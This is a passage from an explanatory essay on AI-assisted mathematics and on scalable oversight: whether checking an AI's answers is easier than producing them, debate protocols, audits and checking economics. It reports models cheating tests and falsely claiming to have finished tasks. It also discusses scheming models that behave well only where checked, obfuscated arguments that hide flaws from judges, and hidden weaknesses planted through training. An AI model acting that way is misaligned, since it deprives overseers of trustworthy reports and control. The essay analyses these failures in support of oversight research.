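Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will excel at proving theorems but stay weak at the rest of mathematics. Models already help explain proofs, as GPT-6 Astra did when Moshkovitz first read the Unique Games proof. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) reports that one author found a proof and the team then had language models look for alternative arguments. One of these led to a substantially shorter proof, which the authors checked and wrote up themselves.

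Explaining the results in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) took more human work. Models had found the first versions of some of the proofs, but these versions had gaps and were too technical, and the authors recognised several of the ideas from earlier papers. They delayed publication to rewrite everything around the underlying geometry. In both cases, the people involved knew their subject well enough to judge which explanations were better.

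AI proofs may be hard to understand because of their structure as well as their prose. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each one cites. Two AI proofs resembled each other almost twice as closely as an AI proof resembled a human one, and changing the prompts made little difference. AI and human proofs were also more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs. The comparison doesn't measure how hard the proofs are to follow, but readers who expect a familiar argument will probably need longer to follow an unfamiliar one.

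Tao expects AI exposition to improve considerably, and sees a danger in that too. Human authors usually leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these tell the reader where to slow down. A model can polish them away, so that hard and easy steps look alike. Cohn argues that nobody can absorb deep understanding passively from even the best teacher or book, because people have to question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. If he is right, better explanations will shorten the work of digestion but can't replace it. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Tao said that digesting it would take time and that a human collaborator could help, according to UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?*

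### What understanding adds to a correct answer

When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He wrote out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took the differences between neighbours, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. Taking differences again gives 12, 18 and 24, and a third time gives 6 and 6. By trying other powers, he found that *n*th powers always end in a constant row of *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

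A proof checker could certify that pattern without showing him where it comes from. Each round of differences lowers the highest power by one and multiplies its coefficient by the old power, so x³ leads to 3x², then 6x, then 6, with smaller terms disappearing along the way. Knowing this, one can see that the pattern holds for any polynomial, so the values of 5x³ + x must end in a constant row of 30. It fails for the powers of 2, because the differences between 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the same numbers keep coming back. Gowers never proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but he says that he understood polynomials much better at school because of those hours, a benefit he would not have got from a finished proof of the theorem.

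Understanding can also show that people have been asking the wrong question. Cohn says that when non-mathematicians bring a problem to mathematicians, they seldom ask the question whose answer would help them most. Mathematicians can make the same mistake. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler argued that every solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But DeMillo and Lipton recall that a solid picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 4. A checker with a precise definition of "solid" could have called the formula true or false, depending on whether the definition allowed holes. Mathematicians argued over such examples for about a century and came to see that V − E + F depends on a shape's holes and cavities. They then began using it to tell shapes apart instead of asking whether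 it always equals 2.

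## Is checking an AI's answer easier than producing it?

Mathematicians can leave a correct theorem unexplained for years without much harm. People who supervise AI systems often have to act on an answer straight away, or reward a system for it during training, whether or not they understand it. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people could not do or fully check unaided. Much of it rests on four premises:

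1. People can recognise a right answer more cheaply than they can produce one.
2. They can still recognise it when an AI system optimises its answers to pass the check.
3. Checks can keep pace with answers.
4. People can find and repair the errors that slip through.

If all four premises hold, people can oversee systems more capable than themselves by checking their output. The fourth premise limits the harm if one of the others fails. A check that misses one error in 20 may be good enough if people catch that error later, but not if the error does irreversible damage.

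### The case for supervising by checking

In 2022, Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He planned to have AI systems do most of that research while people evaluated it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. For example, football fans can tell who is winning even though they could not play at that level, and buyers can compare phones they could not build.

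His best-measured example is peer review at NeurIPS, an AI conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviews take three hours each, or 12 in total. When the organisers gave some papers to two separate committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept 77% of them. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would still agree on 62.5%, mostly by rejecting the same papers. With 77% agreement, each committee would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers clearly learn something in 12 hours, but the experiment didn't test whether their decisions were right.

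Leike expected people to have AI help when evaluating work. He cites an experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. In his preferred method, *recursive reward modelling*, people train AI assistants on evaluation tasks simple enough for people to judge, then use those assistants to evaluate harder work. He didn't expect this to work indefinitely, but thought it only had to work well enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research.

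He also argued that if people can't evaluate alignment research, human researchers have a problem too, because one who found a solution could not convince anyone else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people judge a colleague's work partly by what they know about the colleague, who is usually trying to get the right answer. They have less evidence that an AI system is trying to do the same, so they have to rely more on the work itself.

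Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, made a stronger claim than Leike. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify an AI's contributions to alignment. Christiano gave little argument for the claim and said his main hopes for alignment did not depend on it.

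### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes that checking an answer is generally easier than producing it. He thinks the intuition comes from the class NP, whose problems all have "yes" answers that are easy to confirm with a certificate, so it is not very surprising that checking is easier than solving among them. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, for example with a program that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

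One reply compares this with asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It would be hard to confirm that a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who receives a program that stops only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic can reject it. Other replies suggest asking for a proof that the program stops, and rejecting any proof that is too hard to check.

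Sending doubtful answers back works only if they look doubtful. Another participant in the discussion objected that an adversary would search for wrong answers that look fine, and that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because people let reviewers miss some of the problems. Someone replied that a second AI could look for the problems. Security holes in programs are hard to find but usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and one participant who had read some of the entries found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once they were pointed out.

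AI critics help people reject bad answers more than they help them accept good ones. Suppose a critic reports ten flaws in a program and the programmer fixes them all. The programmer still doesn't know whether the critic missed any others.

Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He thinks most of the goods in his house could be improved cheaply, but buyers don't know which faults to look for and manufacturers have no reason to fix faults that buyers overlook. He expects people who delegate alignment research to have the same trouble. A reader replied that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't noticed. Wentworth answered in the discussion that his argument doesn't require most properties to be hard to check. If people's survival depends on a system having a property they can't check, they can't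 safely delegate the job of making the system safe.

Wentworth is right that checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. The replies show that delegation can still work when people know what they want, can refuse unclear answers and can tolerate some mistakes. His last point is the hardest to answer, because a single property that nobody checked can matter more than the many that were checked.

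### Cheaper for whom?

Whether checking is cheaper also depends on who produces the answer. In First Proof's second round, grading ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions cost far more than producing them, which matters to someone who has to deal with everything the model produces. But grading was still probably cheaper than having the experts solve the problems themselves, and that is the relevant comparison for someone who needs a proof and would otherwise have to find it.

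In experimental science, testing a hypothesis usually takes more work than proposing it. A new drug needs the same clinical trials whether a person or an AI system thought of it, so AI can make proposing ideas almost effortless without greatly reducing the work needed to confirm them.

### Answers optimised to pass

Training rewards a model for answers that its judges approve. A commenter on Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that this rewards research that fools the reviewer as well as good research. Leike accepts that answers designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate. He says, for example, that an AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and that a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Christiano doubts that any fixed scoring system would be safe for an arbitrarily capable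 AI to optimise as hard as it could, but he is more hopeful about training in which the judge improves along with the AI.

In mathematics, a false proof can get past Lean's kernel only through a bug, however fluently it is written. A false proof written in prose is much harder to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, lists convincing but false proofs among the known failures of leading models.

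In materials science, selecting candidates with a check can exploit the check's weaknesses even when no one intends to deceive. Databases list predicted crystals as stable because a calculation gives them low energies. When Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 of these compounds, 11 became disordered, a possibility that the usual calculation ignores. Selecting crystals for low calculated energy had therefore also selected some with a fault the calculation could not detect.

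The pressure to game a check is strongest on tasks that a model can't do. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. Newer models may do better, but whatever the check, any answer that passes on an impossible task is still wrong.

### Debate between AI systems

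Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a second AI system could expose such errors in a debate. Two systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides which one wins. Suppose one system has written a large piece of software and the other argues that one function gives a wrong result. The first defends the function step by step, and the second objects to a step that relies on outside code. The dispute narrows to which version of that code is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

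Debate saves the judge work because it follows only one branch of an argument. If each claim rests on two smaller claims, and this continues for 20 levels, the argument has about a million final steps, but the judge has to examine only one. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so the honest one can always find the branch with the flaw.

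This assumption failed when Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Someone can know that an error exists without knowing where it is. For example, by a theorem of Fermat's, if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime, but this calculation does not reveal its factors, 83 and 97. For a number with hundreds of digits, a similar test is fast, while no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,024 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater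 knows that at least one of these statements is false. But if the smallest factor is equally likely to be in any range, the honest debater has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing which range contains it.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why the test is reliable. Their physics examples worry them more. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right but has an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then does the same with more claims. After ten claims, five are false on average, but nobody knows which, and the debater can use the false ones to support the answer.

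Honest arguments can look just as suspicious. Two honest arguments in the experiments had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument filled in. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If 30 claims each have an independent 99% chance of being true, there is only a 74% chance that all of them are true. A dishonest opponent can therefore say that the argument probably contains a mistake, and the judge can't easily tell this apart from an honest warning.

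Leike proposes rejecting any result that the AI can't support with evidence people can follow. This protects against the trick but also discards some correct answers, so people may have to use a worse solution or do the work themselves.

### The prover–estimator protocol

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the error. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether that estimate is too high or too low. The next round is about that claim. After the last round, a person answers a question small enough to judge directly. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the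 same number of points.

Suppose a false argument rests on 100 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 99% chance of being true and still say that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the 99% estimate is off by only one percentage point. If the prover splits that claim into another 100 in the same way, the next error will be about a hundredth of a percentage point. The prover gets almost no reward, so it no longer benefits from hiding a flaw from both systems.

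The protocol works best for arguments that are not too sensitive to small errors. Suppose each claim in an argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of changing, however the errors are correlated. For example, if 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, overturning ten of the 40 at random would leave 30 studies on each side, with no majority. Each of the 40 has a one in four chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4.

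For an argument with d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- An honest prover that can answer every claim in a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to a/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small error, where a is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computing than the prover.

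Provers that give wrong answers receive lower rewards than honest ones, even if their arguments are unstable. But the protocol also rejects some correct arguments, because it can't distinguish a delicate but sound argument from an obfuscated one.

The guarantees also assume that the person is right about the final question and that training finds the strategies in the theorem. The guaranteed reward can be small, only 1/256 for an honest prover with ρ = 4 and three levels. Computation could be a larger obstacle, because the estimator in the proof keeps a probability for every combination of true and false claims, or about 10¹⁸ probabilities for 60 studies. A trained model might make good estimates with far less computation, but the theorem does not show this.

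A mathematical proof is the worst case for this protocol. If a proof needs all of its q steps, an error in any one of them invalidates it, so ρ equals q, its highest possible value. The guaranteed method then takes more work than checking every step, which proof checkers already do with little computation. Debate would be more useful for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, such as those in reviews of medical trials, where no program can certify the result.

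### Keeping pace and making repairs

Formal checking has kept up with some mathematics produced very quickly, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but human readers have not kept up with the company's October release. Experiments can't keep up either where a single test takes years, as the standard cancer test in rats does. Bowkis and colleagues add that a large volume of AI-written research pressures reviewers to work quickly, which makes them miss more.

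Correcting errors later can make up for some of this. In a July 2026 revision of the prover–estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how they had defined stability. The old definition used conditional probabilities (the chance that one claim is true given the others), while the corrected one uses the separate probability of each claim. The paper's last three authors found and fixed the problem. The delay was tolerable because a wrong theorem about oversight does little harm while it is only in a preprint.

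Physicists also corrected a much larger mistake. In the nineteenth century, most of them believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley failed to detect its expected effects in 1887, and Einstein's special relativity made it unnecessary in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that whole fields can misjudge an idea and still recover, but they think fields recover less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology. In 2015, a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology experiments and got a statistically significant result in only about 36% of them.

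If researchers wrongly conclude that an advanced AI system is safe, a company may release it, and it may cause harm before anybody finds and fixes the mistake. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. But he notes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to correct their errors in time.

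### Work with a score and work without one

Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI systems will become best at tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Training can use millions of attempts when a program can grade each one, as with a Sudoku puzzle, but very few when an expert has to spend a day on each. AI systems therefore end up better at verifiable tasks than at open-ended ones, and scores on the verifiable tasks don't measure the difference.

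Some developers expect skills learned on verifiable tasks to carry over to tasks that are harder to verify. Models do write well, although no program can fully grade an essay. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge ordinary writing well, so training had reliable feedback. They worry more about tasks that have no clear standard and that people judge badly, such as deciding what an experiment shows about a future AI system.

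Alignment research includes both kinds of work. Carlsmith divides research into three groups by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Whether a measurement improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
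| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Criticising a safety plan that nobody can test yet |

The division is based on the evidence available for checking the work, regardless of how original it is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and predictions, so Carlsmith would not call it conceptual research. He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment experiments, which often run at computer speed and give researchers direct access to the model they are studying.

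In 2026 Anthropic reported results that support his optimism. Its AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, and each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. The agents' best method for reducing deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did well in a separate audit based on longer conversations. These further tests make it less likely that the agents had just exploited the original benchmark, but they still measure only behaviour in tests. Someone has to judge whether that behaviour will continue when a more capable model has real opportunities to cause harm.

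Carlsmith thinks conceptual research is much harder to evaluate, because people have a poor record of settling disagreements in fields such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future. Splitting up the work may not help enough. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were divided into small pieces and AI systems debated each one. But he points out that at first, people only need to evaluate research at the level of top human experts, which is much easier than evaluating work far beyond anyone's ability.

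### How well can anyone judge AI research?

Three studies from 2026 measured how well AI models or human experts judge machine learning research. None tested conceptual alignment research, which is probably harder to judge than the work they tested.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment proposals based on published papers and made a second version of each with a serious flaw in its method. They then asked models to pick the sounder version, showing each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders. Random guessing would be right in both orders for 25% of pairs, and Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Human reviewers estimated that only 86% of the pairs were valid, so some of the apparent mistakes may come from invalid pairs. But the models' choices also depended heavily on the order, and they favoured flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional.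 A system trained to score well with such a judge could learn to add convincing details to a bad experiment.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote a missing section of a good research paper. AI judges preferred the model's version to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writing model and the judge. The paper treats this as a failure of judgement, which assumes that the expert's section was better. That is probably true of most sections in carefully chosen papers, but not all. Its remedy was to adjust the grading criteria, using good human-written sections, until the judges preferred human writing. The adjusted criteria also worked on new papers. They may reward better writing, but they may also reward signs that a human wrote the text.

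Experts often disagree too. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), experts compared 60 proposals from a small model with proposals based on published papers. The model's proposals won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. The experts were unanimous in only 5–12% of cases, depending on the question. Three people choosing "win", "tie" or "loss" at random would be unanimous 11% of the time. The proposals may have been equally good, but if some were better, the experts could not reliably agree on which.

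Judging each paper perfectly would not be enough to decide whether an AI system is safe, because somebody also has to combine the results. Suppose researchers start with a 50% chance that a new model is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or 50 times higher, even though every paper reports its results correctly.

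Bowkis and colleagues think this problem will be worse when AI agents write the papers, since copies of one model have the same training and may have the same blind spots. The agents' errors may also be unfamiliar to human reviewers. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues also say that current oversight methods don't handle related uncertainties well. This assessment is more credible because one of the co-authors, Irving, helped invent debate and the prover–estimator protocol.

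Carlsmith would use AI first for the alignment research that people can test, including research on better ways to evaluate the research they can't. For example, researchers could train a model on easy problems and see whether it stays reliable on harder ones that they can still grade. If it did, that would be some evidence that it is also reliable on problems they can't grade, unless the model was scheming and behaved well only where it expected people to check.

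Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on work whose quality is already known. Non-experts with AI help could judge research that specialists can grade, or AI agents could continue finished projects whose results were not in their training data. These tests would show how much AI help improves people's judgement. They would not reveal mistakes that the specialists make, so they are least informative about conceptual questions on which specialists have no agreed answer.

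## Oversight rules for when checks are scarce

Even when people know how to check an AI system's work, they may not have time to check all of it. Mathematicians, research funders and software projects already face this problem, and their practices suggest some general rules. How well each rule works depends on whether the producer is careful, careless or trying to get bad work accepted.

### The economics of checking

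Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat checking as the scarce input in an economy of AI agents. In their model, people can safely hand a task to an agent if the agent costs less than a person's wage and checking the result costs less than the user's budget for checks. More computing power keeps making agents cheaper, but the cost of a check falls much more slowly because it depends on how long mistakes take to show and how many experienced people can spot them. They think chatbots and image generators caught on early because users can judge the output quickly (a picture takes seconds).

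Companies may use AI agents' work unchecked when checking costs them more than it saves them. Suppose an AI-written contract has a 1% chance of containing an error that would cost $100,000, and a lawyer can reliably find such errors for $200. The check is worth doing because it prevents an expected loss of $1,000. But a company that would bear only a tenth of the loss saves only $100 on average by checking, so it will skip the lawyer. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which make companies bear more of the harm they cause.

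The paper is a theoretical model and doesn't measure how fast the gap between the two costs is growing. Its description of slow human checking fits clinical trials better than mathematical proofs, which it counts as easy to verify. Saunders (2026) argues in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?* that checks are also scarce because almost nobody earns more by doing more of them.

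### Seven rules and how they fail

In this table, a careless producer makes honest mistakes and doesn't look for them, while a strategic one wants bad work to pass.

| Rule | Assumption | Failure with a careless producer | Failure with a strategic producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The producer supplies a certificate | The certificate settles the question people care about | Certifies a slightly different claim | Picks a claim that is easy to certify but misleading |
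| The producer reports all attempts | Someone can confirm the count | Keeps no record of abandoned attempts | Fails in private, or pads the list with easy problems |
| Producers limit output to what others can check | Producers can tell which of their results are best | Sends whatever is finished first | Spreads the output over many names or places |
| Auditors check a random sample | Auditors recognise a flaw when they see one | Makes rare but serious mistakes that the sample misses | Plants one flaw, or a kind that auditors can't recognise |
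| The producer pays for checking | The payment doesn't influence the verdict | Treats the fee as a running cost | Hires the most lenient checker |
| Cheap checks come before costly ones | The cheap check rarely rejects good work | Fixes only what the cheap check reports | Learns to pass the cheap check |
| People use AI first where checks are reliable | Good results there predict good results elsewhere | Moves on to harder tasks too soon | Behaves well only where checks are reliable |

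### Certificates and records of attempts

Software security shows how certificates can save a checker's time. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws and reports them to the maintainers, the programmers, often volunteers, who look after each project. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each finding's record includes steps for reproducing the flaw and identifies a file that demonstrates it. A maintainer who follows the steps and sees the program crash knows the bug is real without trusting Claude. The crash doesn't show how serious the bug is or whether Claude's suggested fix is safe.

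Anthropic also adds an entry to a public ledger before it reveals each finding. The entry is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from the full description of the finding. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Withdrawn entries stay on the ledger, so the company can't quietly delete its mistakes.

However, the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, not every attempt. On 2 November 2026 it had 7,349 entries, while Claude had produced 37,966 possible flaws. A producer could commit to a full list of problems before starting work, but a strategic one would try the problems in private first and list only those it had solved. First Proof's second round avoided this because the organisers ran the AI systems themselves on problems the developers had never seen.

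### Limiting output to checking capacity

NIH (2025), the US government's main funder of medical research, said in a policy notice that AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It now accepts up to six applications a year from each lead researcher. Like arXiv's monthly cap, this limit does not change with the number of available reviewers.

GitHub offers a limit on submissions that tightens automatically when reviewers fall behind. Outsiders propose changes to a project through *pull requests*, which a maintainer has to accept or reject. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that a project can now cap how many requests each outside contributor has open at once, including those opened by the contributor's AI agents. If the cap is three and reviews take a week, a contributor can send three requests a week.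 If reviews take three weeks, the same cap allows only one a week.

The cap doesn't limit the number of contributors, so 1,000 people could still have 3,000 requests open. GitHub concedes that the cap doesn't stop someone from sending requests to hundreds of projects at once. Three maintainers praise the feature on GitHub's page, but GitHub chose the quotes and gives no figures on whether the accepted code improved.

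Anthropic's security work shows what happens when only one stage of checking expands. Anthropic (2026) publishes these counts on its disclosure dashboard.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after the firms' review | 1,862 |
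| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. This rate may not apply to the remaining candidates, because Anthropic prioritises the most serious ones. It also counts bugs that maintainers already knew about or won't repair. Even so, slow repair is a bigger obstacle than false alarms. Maintainers have repaired only 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, so hiring more firms would mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue. Some had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design repairs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

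Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* ties output to checking capacity. Before sending a project large numbers of findings, Anthropic tries to agree with its maintainers on a pace they can sustain. The policy exempts flaws that attackers are already using, since delay would help the attackers. But from January 2027 it also shortens the usual wait before Anthropic makes a flaw public, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Maintainers may therefore receive fewer reports at once but have less time for each.

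A limit can also apply to unfinished work. Saunders describes a toy model by Terence Tao in which mathematicians used to solve 100 hard problems and write up 90 of them carefully. AI raises the number of solutions to 5,000, but careful papers increase only to 500, because writing each one still takes three weeks. If mathematicians released only what they had written up carefully, readers would get more than five times as many good papers as before, without 4,500 poor ones mixed in. The remaining solutions would have to wait, and people might waste time on problems that somebody had already solved.

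Some projects refuse AI contributions rather than check them. Godot Engine (2026), which makes free software for building games, bans autonomous AI agents and substantial AI-written code, and wants newcomers to start with small fixes. These rules protect reviewers' time, but they also exclude good code and rely on contributors to admit they used AI.

### How many results to audit

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 results and 2% of them, or 20, are flawed. A person checks 50 at random and always recognises a flaw. Each result has a 98% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 50 are sound is about 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The audit therefore misses every flaw more than a third of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the number of checks n has to satisfy 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives 149, or roughly 150. (The exact figures are slightly lower, 35% and 138 checks, because the auditor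 never picks the same result twice.)

Auditors don't always recognise flaws. If they spot only 60% of the flaws they examine, 50 checks have a 55% chance of finding nothing, and it takes about 250 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a flaw. Finding one flaw leaves the other 19 in place, so an audit is mainly useful for deciding whether to trust the whole batch.

Random audits are much worse at finding a single dangerous result. If only one of the 1,000 results is dangerous, 50 checks find it 5% of the time, and a 95% chance takes 950 checks. Auditors can do better if they know where to look. If the dangerous result must be among 100 that deal with computer security, for example, using 40 of the 50 checks on that group raises the chance of finding it to 40%. The other ten checks are still useful outside the group, because a strategic producer who knows which group gets the most checks will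 put the dangerous result elsewhere.

Audits can also discourage bad work if flaws are penalised. A producer that saves $100 by skipping its own check of a result, and faces a 5% chance of an audit, gains from skipping unless the penalty for a flaw is more than $2,000. If auditors recognise only 60% of flaws, the penalty has to be more than about $3,300. These figures assume that skipping the check always leaves a flaw. If it only sometimes does, the penalty has to be higher.

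### Who pays for checking

In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when producers hire their own checkers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Some auditors charged less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that they often didn't take them. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half continued as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had independent experts repeat 20% of their visits. In the second year these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

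For soot and other particles in the air, auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Independent measurements put only 19% in that range, and most of the true readings were above the limit. Under the new system, auditors' reports were still too favourable, but much less so. They put 39% of readings in that range, compared with a true figure of 14%. The plants also polluted less, and one measure of water pollution fell by about half. The experiment changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the auditors' pay from the plants.

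The researchers also tested extra government inspections, which raised the number of visits per plant from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator rarely imposed costly penalties, and the preliminary results showed no significant drop in pollution. More checking may therefore achieve little if those who fail face no consequences.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as nonbinding. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has the same reason to please its client as the auditors in Gujarat had.

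*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and suggests that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality. These precautions should help, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would address that more directly, though this requires a large enough pool of qualified auditors. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence proposes a similar separation for mathematics, in which AI companies provide money and existing non-profits decide how to spend it.

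Public funding doesn't guarantee independence either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked staff at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office.

Fees can discourage weak submissions and pay for checks. IJCAI-ECAI, an AI conference, charges $100 per paper but waives the fee if none of the authors appears on another submission (*Primary Paper Initiative*, 2025). The money supports reviewers, and the conference gives the best of them discounts on registration. If reviewing takes 12 hours, as at NeurIPS, $100 pays about $8 an hour, which is far too little to buy an expert's time. A well-funded company would barely notice the fee, and authors can avoid it by putting different names on each paper.

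A refundable deposit would target weak work better. If the deposit were $900, a producer whose papers pass 90% of the time would lose an average of $90 per paper, while one whose papers pass 10% of the time would lose $810. But the organisers would earn money by rejecting papers unless somebody else kept the forfeited deposits. Universities can also reward checking with credit. Harvard CMSA recommends crediting people who turn a verified AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics.

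### Which checks and tasks come first

A cheap check can reduce the number of expensive ones. Suppose an automatic test costs $1 per result and rejects half of 1,000 results, while an expert costs $100 per result. Testing first costs $51,000 in total, compared with $100,000 for sending everything to the expert. If the producer learns to pass the test every time, all 1,000 results reach the expert and the total rises to $101,000. The test then adds $1,000 without rejecting anything, and people may also trust the results more because they passed it.

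Catalini and colleagues use two disasters to show what can happen when people rely on a new product before they can check it properly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold complex bundles of loans whose risks few buyers could assess. In the late 1950s, companies sold thalidomide as a sedative before anyone knew that it caused severe birth defects. Users could confirm within hours that it helped them sleep, but they couldn't detect the harm to unborn children that way.

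Their examples of safe uses are mathematical proofs and protein folding. Proofs with a formal version are a good example, but protein folding is a weaker one because confirming a predicted shape can still take a laboratory experiment. The rule also postpones the hardest decisions. Success on checkable tasks gives companies a reason to extend AI to tasks without good checks, and those that don't wait may gain an advantage over their competitors.

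### Errors that people can't undo

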